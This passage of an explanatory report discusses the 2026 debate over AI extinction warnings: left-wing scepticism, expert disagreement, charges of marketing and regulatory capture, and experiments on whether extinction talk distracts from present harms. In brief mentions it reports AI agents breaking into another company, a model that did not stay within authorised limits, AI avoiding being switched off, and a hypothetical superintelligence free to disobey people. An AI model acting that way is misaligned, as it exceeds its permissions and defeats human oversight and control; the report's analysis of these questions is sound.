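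Lovely and Gita Jackson are both suspicious of the companies' motives. Because the companies pursue profit, Lovely expects them to build something dangerous, while Jackson doesn't believe what they say about their products. The main difference between the two writers seems to be whether they think the technology could work.

In February 2026, Kagan-Kans argued in *Transformer* that the left had largely refused to engage with AI. He quoted *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* describing chatbots as systems that predict or rearrange words. He blamed this partly on universities. Researchers who expect rapid progress tend to join companies, where they can get enough computing power, so people who listen mainly to academics hear mostly from sceptics. He also quoted Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who doesn't share the sceptics' view, as saying that they distrust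 the industry because it had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which Bruenig considers useless for production.

Kagan-Kans mainly worried that people who think AI is fake will see no need to regulate or prepare for it. But he thought left-wing politicians were doing better than intellectuals. Senator Bernie Sanders was already warning of AI's dangers. LabourList reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez treat human-level AI as a near-term possibility.

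His quotations show that prominent left-wing publications have printed this view, but not how common it is on the left, because he chose them himself and didn't count the articles that took AI seriously. In most of the quotations, the writers deny that AI thinks or understands, which isn't quite the same as denying that it is useful or dangerous. He also cited a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. The survey measured use, and a consultant can think AI is very powerful but refuse to use it on principle.

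One of the essay's readers, a historian, thought it misjudged scholars in the humanities. The historian wrote that these scholars worried less about whether chatbots worked than about students using them before learning to do the work themselves. The historian often heard that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, but saw this as a way of coping with the damage it had done to teaching. If the historian is right, some people who call AI useless are distressed by how well it works.

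Merchant (2026), in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, replied about a week later. He pointed to polls in which Americans were more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, successful campaigns against data centres, majority support for AI laws in states where legislators had proposed them, and public sympathy for the striking actors and screenwriters. He argued that much of this came from left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on workers, energy supplies and artists, though he said the AI companies' chief executives had also helped frighten people.

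Merchant's evidence shows that Americans are wary of AI, but not that the left persuaded them to be. Until 2025 Republicans were the more worried party in Pew's surveys, which would be odd if left-wing criticism were the main cause. The polls also don't show what people think AI can do. Merchant doesn't think AI is useless, and he told the Carnegie Endowment that there was little dispute that it could write code.

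So Merchant and Kagan-Kans could both be right. The left's criticisms can be popular even if many of its writers underestimate the technology.

In a reply in Aftermath, Jackson rejected the idea of a contest between left and right. Jackson wrote that business had generally embraced AI and workers hadn't, whatever their politics. Jackson also denied that the left hates technology, saying that every leftist Jackson knew was enthusiastic about high-speed trains or mRNA vaccines.

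Catherine Bracy, who works on AI policy at TechEquity, a progressive group in California, mostly agreed with Kagan-Kans. In *The Critics are Right*, she says that anyone working on AI policy on the left has to admit that the dismissive view is widespread there. This is one person's impression, but TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations, so she is probably a better guide to activists' opinions than a selection of magazine articles.

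Bracy thinks it doesn't matter politically whether AI is close to human ability, because it is already changing society. She attributes the public's hostility largely to the industry's behaviour. In her view, the left has failed to turn that hostility into a political programme, partly because it talks about corporate power and "algorithmic bias" while other people worry about their children and relationships. She doesn't see how the left could lead on AI after conceding that the technology is unimportant.

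Later reports support parts of each account. In June, *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Dean Jackson, 2026) described a show of hands in an AI workshop at a large progressive conference. About half of those present used AI regularly, and roughly as many thought it caused more problems than it solved. People who go to an AI workshop aren't typical activists, but the result suggests that progressives were divided. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) supports Bracy more than Merchant. It reported in September that Democrats had done little to turn public anger at AI into a platform, except on data centres.

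Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reports that the right was divided too. It describes Joe Lonsdale, who argued for AI, as on the defensive for most of the debate. His opponent complained that relationships were becoming more "synthetic", an objection that could hold even if AI works well.

### What divides experts

Koçak and colleagues studied where arguments about AI risk diverge, using 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an American interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model combined the results and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, values and definitions.

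The guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest. In 82% of pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For those pairs, the researchers used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. For each kind of premise, the table compares its share of the root disagreements with the share expected from how often the speakers used it. The figures for definitions are 100 minus the sum of the others.

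| What the speakers disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, agreed about what AI can do today. They disagreed over whether its abilities would grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. AI's current abilities mattered less to the disagreement than expected. Definitions were also a minor source of disagreement, and the dispute over whether AI "understands" is largely about a definition.

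The optimists' scepticism about AI's capabilities was a forecast. One of their main arguments, which ten guests made, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another, which would apply even to a very capable system, was that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful, because people design it and it doesn't evolve.

The guests are a poor sample of sceptics, however, because someone who thinks the whole subject is nonsense is unlikely to spend hours discussing it on a technology podcast. The many pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so a few talkative guests could have a big effect.

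In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The first view is different from thinking AI doesn't work. Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may have been unconcerned because they didn't know the arguments, or they may not have bothered to read about a danger they considered far-fetched.

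### What the public notices

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, studied how 960 Americans thought about AI's failures. They wrote 24 scenarios covering 12 kinds of failure by an imaginary chatbot, Waso. In one, a person asks Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend has an allergy. Eight experts checked which failure each scenario illustrated, and the researchers assigned participants to scenarios at random.

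Participants were widely aware of visible failures in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures caused by developers' choices, such as collecting data badly. People who judge AI mainly by its visible mistakes could easily conclude that it is too stupid to be a serious danger, but the study was about everyday uses and didn't test this.

Li and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, apart from misinformation and unhelpful answers. This fits a view of AI as error-prone but not very threatening. Another study they cite found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. Similarly, YouGov found in 2023 that frequent AI users were more worried about extinction than people who had never used AI, though people who use a chatbot often don't necessarily think highly of it.

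None of these studies compares people's opinions of AI's abilities with their fear of catastrophe. To do that, a pollster would have to ask the same people what AI can do now, what they expect it to do in ten years, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. The question about the future is probably the most important, since even LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree about what AI can do now.

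## Do people take the warnings for marketing?

In Politico's poll of September 2026, 26% of Americans said that AI leaders warn of human extinction as a form of marketing, while about half thought the leaders believed what they were saying. Commentators who make the charge usually say either that the warnings attract customers and investors by making AI seem powerful, or that they help large companies obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Either claim could be true even if AI is dangerous.

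### Danger as advertising

A company that says its product could end civilisation is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that people who believe AI is that powerful will also believe it can handle their work emails. Serazio thinks the industry needs customers to have that much faith in it because it is so expensive and its business model is unproven. An essay in Undark adds that the warnings make businesses and schools afraid of being left behind, and politicians afraid of losing to China.

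Most companies with a dangerous product keep quiet about the danger. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the AI warnings "doom trolling", and a reader who commented on his post pointed out that fossil fuel companies had concealed the harm they did. But a danger can help sell a product only if it comes from the same ability that customers are paying for. Climate change doesn't make petrol a better fuel, while an AI clever enough to design a deadly virus might also design useful drugs.

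Brian Merchant argued early on, in a spring 2023 Los Angeles Times column, that OpenAI's apocalyptic talk helped it sell software to other businesses. Hendrix gives the column's headline as "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be".

Critics can also promote a company's product without being paid to. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product but predicts bad results instead of good ones. He criticized *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the power of social media, on these grounds. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) applies a similar argument to the backlash against AI. It argues that when frightened people talk about AI as a single agent that is becoming independent of humans, they reinforce the view of AI that companies want investors to hold.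 Both arguments can hold even if everyone involved is sincere.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Large companies can benefit even from strict rules, because the cost of following them often depends little on a company's size. Suppose safety tests and audits cost $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half.

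AI companies may need this protection more than most. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) argues that they lack a "moat", something that makes it hard for customers to leave, and cites a large American law firm that is building its own AI system. It also points out that railway companies used federal regulation to protect their profits in the 19th century.

David Sacks has made the charge most persistently. On a podcast in May 2025 he said that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic was exaggerating such dangers and had an "agenda". By October he was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he compared a proposed testing body to the office where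 Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks evidently thinks he can accuse Anthropic of scaremongering without believing that AI is safe, since he has a frightening scenario of his own, in which a company trains a superintelligence to see itself as a new species that is free to disobey people.

The companies also disagree among themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that election campaign groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others were attacking "doomers" and saying that the rules doomers wanted would favour Anthropic. It would be odd for some of the industry's biggest companies to fund these attacks if the whole industry used doom as a sales pitch. But Anthropic could still have a commercial motive for its warnings, since it could gain from rules its rivals oppose.

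### The response to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate with one another, and that governments eventually reach international agreements. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions ranging from suspicion of a ploy before Anthropic's stock-market flotation to complaints that slowing down was nowhere near enough. The timing encouraged the suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its flotation papers.

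On the American right, critics mostly made the capture charge. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicted that the plan would stifle new companies, and noted that Anthropic had since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. There is a similar legal difficulty. Kommersant's *Politico* points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all agreed to slow down, it could look like collusion between competitors under American law.

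*Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, a comment in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, welcomed the appeal but suggested almost the opposite motive, that Amodei might want to pre-empt government regulation by having the industry supervise itself. Rules that shut out rivals have to be expensive and binding, while self-supervision appeals to companies because it is neither. Amodei could have both motives only if the companies controlled the expensive rules.

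His second essay, on 30 November, partly answered The Tribune. He proposed that the government should be able to block the training and internal use of a dangerous model, as well as its release. That power would affect Anthropic and any new company trying to catch up with it, but start-ups that didn't train the most advanced models might hardly notice it. The proposal did not satisfy critics who already suspected regulatory capture. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduced a joke that retitled the first essay "We Must Regulate My Competition", and described the proposal as a plan to put people with ties to Anthropic in charge of AI development.

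Chinese critics made the same accusation against the United States rather than a company. Alberto quotes the state newspaper *Global Times* as saying the plan would hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Several of the American critics accepted that AI was dangerous. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) said that AI posed "real risks" but wanted evidence before politicians restricted a whole industry. PJ Media also thought some regulation might be necessary. These critics objected mainly to Amodei's remedy and to the people who would run it. President Trump went further and spoke of a "sick conspiracy" to claim that AI was getting out of control, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet.

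### How many people believe the charge

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at the University of Cambridge, told Transformer that people new to the subject hear chief executives say their technology might destroy the world, and then see them build it. He said these people conclude that the executives are either "complete psychopaths" or don't believe what they say.

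Amodei offers a third explanation. *AI CEOs are scaring America* (Axios, 2026) reports his argument that responsible companies should build the most powerful AI, with strong safeguards, before less careful competitors do. The argument is consistent, but someone who simply wanted to keep building AI might make it too. The article also quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who said on a conference call that the warnings were partly fundraising, partly a way for the companies to justify their existence and probably "a little part ego". It adds that the warnings might also be honest.

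The doubters in Politico's poll said the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls them a "loud minority". About another quarter of respondents chose neither sincerity nor marketing, going by the totals in The Express Tribune. The question presented the two as alternatives, so people who agree with Serazio that a warning can be both had no obvious answer. It also left out regulatory capture as a possible motive. Respondents who thought Amodei was sincere did not necessarily think he was right.

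People can believe that AI company leaders are sincere and still not trust them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Since 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. If the two polls describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans thought the leaders were sincere about extinction but didn't trust them in general.

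People can distrust someone's intentions and still respect their knowledge. A tenant may think her landlord is greedy and careless, but if he says the boiler is about to explode, she will leave the building. She believes him partly because the admission hurts him. American courts use similar reasoning when they accept some second-hand statements that were against the speaker's interests. If the tenant then learns that the landlord also sells boilers, his warning becomes less convincing. The marketing charge weakens AI companies' warnings in the same way, by giving people a reason to think a company's apparent confession is good for business.

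Distrust can also add to the fear if people think the companies are reckless. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that people outside the labs increasingly hear the warnings as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe with its next generation of aircraft. But the polls don't show that executives persuaded anyone. People may have become worried because of the attack on Hugging Face or films they saw long before.

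### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Two studies come close to giving people the same warning under different names, without quite doing it.

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen, with separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women. In July 2026, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August the firm replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and they no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

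This suggests that an incident may persuade people who are unmoved by an executive's opinion. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it didn't randomly assign participants to the two versions. Focus groups are also too small to give reliable percentages. In the July round, participants supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may be able to win support for rules without changing people's minds about executives' motives.

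Severin Field did use random assignment in his survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Each expert read one of four texts:

- a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, a professor and textbook author
- an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
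- a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, for comparison

The texts made different arguments, so even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't show whether the experts were responding to the author or to the argument. There were also only about 28 experts per text, too few to detect a small effect.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that university researchers and international bodies were among the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety. About one in five trusted nobody. But people don't always know what persuades them, and a professor they say they trust may have less effect than an executive they see on television every week.

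### What the companies gave up

One way to judge whether executives are sincere is to look for actions that would make little sense if they didn't believe their own warnings, and there were a few in autumn 2026. Anthropic said its delay of at least six weeks in pretraining was meant to improve the next model's security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its makers' intentions). According to Kommersant, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because of questions about safety. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

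These decisions lost the companies time and possibly money, but a sceptic could explain most of them in other ways. Businesses wouldn't want to buy a model that doesn't stay within its limits, so shelving it may have been ordinary quality control. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining six weeks earlier. And OpenAI could postpone its flotation and still raise money privately, as The Express Tribune's headlines that week suggested it was trying to do.

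Other actions fit the marketing charge better. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and went public in November at about four times that valuation. Amodei published his appeal to slow down between the two events. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, calls the company hypocritical for revising its safety commitments before going public. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic was easing its restrictions to avoid slowing down. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer promised to pause when it lacked both adequate safeguards and a significant lead over competitors.

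Fundraising doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, though. If he really thinks a careful company has to reach powerful AI first, he needs enormous amounts of money, and stopping alone would leave development to companies he considers less careful. A cynic in his position would do many of the same things. The weakened pledge is better evidence against the company, mainly because it shows that its promises are unreliable under competition, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

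If the warnings are marketing, they haven't made the public like AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* says that AI founders seem baffled when people take them at their word. The Hugging Face attack was also awkward as advertising. It showed that OpenAI's agents were capable, but few businesses want software that breaks into other companies. Investors may react differently, and Anthropic's flotation suggests that talk of extinction didn't put them off. The warnings could still be a sales pitch to investors, but they have worked badly as an appeal to ordinary people.

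### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The marketing charge is much weaker against people who don't profit from AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are academics, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began warning the public. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", accusing the companies of hiding risks rather than advertising them. As quoted by AI Consciousness Tracker, they wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking out.

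Critics have looked for other motives. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* argues that people who know a lot about AI have incentives for doomsaying, and The Blaze describes alarm about AI as a route to celebrity and political influence. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but some commentators were unconvinced, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*. Wilcox points out that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. That shows someone wanted his warning to reach more people, which a sincere campaigner would also want.

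Companies can benefit from warnings even when the people giving them are sincere. CMSWire accepts that some people who warn of doom may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but says that companies with a lot to gain made them prominent. If 20 of 100 researchers expected a catastrophe and companies gave most of the publicity to those 20, the public would get a false idea of what researchers think. Such selective publicity is a good reason to survey experts instead of relying on the ones who appear in the news, but it isn't evidence that the 20 are wrong.

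A company's warning can be true even if its motive is bad. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will be catastrophic. If companies were equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real, a warning should leave her estimate at 20%. If they warned 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise her estimate to about 27%. Her estimate should fall only if companies were more likely to warn of false dangers than of real ones. That is possible, since a company might advertise an imaginary danger and conceal a real one, but it would be strange for so many independent scientists to describe the same imaginary danger.

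Past false alarms are a better reason for doubt than motive alone. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about fake news, impersonation and spam. The Blaze points out that GPT-2 now looks primitive. A company that has raised false alarms deserves less attention the next time. However, OpenAI hadn't said that GPT-2 could kill everyone, and later models have produced a lot of the spam it was worried about.

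Hostility to AI may also have made people more willing to listen to a warning from someone who had left the industry. Fortune (2026) contrasts Coxon's resignation with Hinton's in May 2023, when data centres weren't yet a political issue and there was no real backlash for his warning to build on. Coxon's post went viral, and politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz took up the subject. But Coxon resigned two months after the Hugging Face attack, so his warning might have spread widely even without the backlash.

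## Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms, and which warnings persuade?

In short experiments, reading about extinction hasn't consistently made people less worried about the harms AI already does. It is less clear whether talk of extinction takes money or lawmakers' time away from dealing with those harms. Extinction warnings can change people's beliefs, but in a large American message test, warnings about jobs and children did more to make people want to act.

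### Attention, money and lawmakers' time

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, an arts and humanities scholar said that superintelligence was easy to talk about because writers had told such good stories about it. The scholar added that this didn't make it the greatest risk.

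The claim became prominent after the pause letter of March 2023. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied in a statement published on 31 March by Gebru's research organisation, the DAIR Institute (2023). They warned against being distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers, took people's data, spread synthetic media and concentrated power among a few people. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for what their systems produced. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said it addressed none of the ongoing harms. That was a little unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and the automation of jobs. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes another co-author,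 Margaret Mitchell, as saying that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people didn't have.

Critics say extinction warnings draw public attention, money and policymakers' focus away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Joy Buolamwini wrote in 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and legislators' attention from existing ones. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Any of these complaints could be true without the others. For example, newspapers could report mostly on killer robots while foundations kept funding research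 into biased software.

Not everyone who makes the claim is a critic of the industry. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company that doesn't want special rules for its most powerful models could find this argument useful.

### Does the argument hold up?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the distraction claim as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

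- it increases hype and investment
- technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves
- companies steer public discussion towards the future
- politicians write laws for future systems

The second premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms if it has these effects. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues checked whether each effect exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether the effect would distract from present harms.

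They found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives had also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. Companies had to respond to present harms because those harms damaged their brands. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

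Swoboda and colleagues nonetheless concede that extinction warnings could distract somewhat from present harms. Removing biased material from training data, for example, helps with a present harm but may do nothing to prevent a loss of control, so a team with one budget would have to choose. The researchers' examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not that politicians did as much as they would have without the extinction debate. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

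Suppose a parliamentary committee held 10 hearings a year on AI before ChatGPT, all about present harms, and now holds 30, half of them about catastrophe. Present harms now get 15 hearings, which is more than before but a smaller share of the total. If the committee would have held 20 hearings on present harms had nobody mentioned extinction, the warnings displaced five. We can count the hearings that took place, but we have to guess how many would have covered present harms without the warnings.

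Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side of the dispute. Google searches for well-known AI ethics researchers and organisations had mostly stayed level or risen after that spring's warnings. Grunewald also used a model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected other searches, controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. One exception was copyright, the artists' grievance, where the estimated effect was moderately negative, although searches for copyright rose overall. Grunewald admitted that the model was too simple to be accurate.

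Funding hadn't collapsed either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so these figures can rule out only a very quick loss of funding. Britain's AI Safety Summit that month is better evidence for the distraction claim, because three of its four risk discussions were on subjects related to existential risk.

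Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, has since said he was wrong that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In his view, the ethics and safety camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they have generally been unwilling to work together. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, still treats the effects on funding and regulators as an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

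Later search data suggest that extinction never had much of the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked Google searches worldwide from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but were rare even then. News of suicides linked to chatbots caused much larger peaks in searches for "AI suicide". After the largest of these, in August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" also rose, as they had not after the statement or the British summit.

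### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public attention directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

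Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would respond to the content rather than the tone.

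Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of getting a change at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

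| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
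| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, though only by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings for present harms also rose, but only one of the changes was statistically significant. If people had a fixed amount of worry, those ratings should have fallen.

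In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. This fall of 0.42 is the main evidence for distraction, and it only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance. But the third experiment had no British participants, and it asked everyone about every outcome, whereas people in the second rated only one outcome of each kind. Either difference could have affected the result.

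In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. Participants rated present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of both about equally, and AI's benefits about the same. Anyone picturing the end of humanity would surely have rated its impact much higher than that of misinformation, so some participants may not have taken the question literally.

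The experiments measured people's answers right after they read five headlines once. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also give every danger a high score, whereas a foundation that funds one project has less money for the next. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank dangers, sign a petition or judge policies, but their article tests the distraction claim only with the three kinds of rating. No experiment of this kind could show how the warnings affect research grants or a parliament's timetable.

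### Why some people reject the extinction statement

The backlash raises the opposite possibility, that people who are angry about present harms reject warnings of extinction. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read only about present harms, but their article reports only the effects of the extinction headlines. They also used factor analysis, a method that finds which answers tend to go together, and found that existential and present risks formed two separate clusters, so people don't treat them as a single danger. People who are more concerned about one could still tend to be more concerned about the other.

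Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined in 2023 why people reject extinction warnings. Of 1,101 Americans, 342 disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The researchers sorted the dissenters' written reasons into themes, and one answer could fit more than one theme.

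| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, often because it isn't sentient | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Hardly any of these reasons resemble the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. The "other priorities" were mostly nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The statement had named the first two, which invited objections to the comparison. None of the themes was that AI's present harms deserved the attention instead, or that the warnings were marketing. A few people came close, including one who thought AI ethics was "definitely undervalued" and another who saw more danger in governments using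 AI on their own people. In 2023, few of those who disagreed with the statement gave anger at AI as their reason, and some disagreed because they liked AI.

Contempt for AI's abilities extended beyond the 5% to some people who said AI wasn't a threat yet. One said that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities noted that readers worried about AI safety might be surprised by how many people thought a danger that didn't exist yet needed no attention now. Those people may have assumed there would be time to deal with it later.

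Younger people were more likely to say that other things mattered more (43% of those below the median age, compared with 28% of those above it). The researchers hadn't predicted this difference, so it needs confirming, and young Americans have become much more negative about AI since then. The sample also wasn't nationally representative. People can't always say why they believe something, and someone who dislikes being frightened may write that climate change is more urgent.

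### Belief, priority and action

A warning can persuade people by changing their beliefs, such as how likely they think extinction is. It can also change how important they think AI is compared with other problems, or lead them to act, for example by signing a petition or changing their vote. A change in belief doesn't always lead to the other changes, since a person can accept that a supervolcano might devastate the world and never think about it when voting.

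In a mid-2026 poll of American voters by The Argument, only about 7% of those who thought extinction from AI was likely put AI among their top two issues. If a campaign convinced another 10 voters in every 100 that extinction was likely, and they behaved like those who already thought so, fewer than one of the 10 would make AI a top issue. A campaign about jobs that led 3 more voters in every 100 to make AI a top issue would raise AI's political importance over four times as much, even if it convinced nobody that AI could kill everyone.

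A test of one kind of persuasion can therefore predict the others poorly. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines changed beliefs a little, but this doesn't mean the headlines would have changed anyone's vote.

### An evening at Harvard

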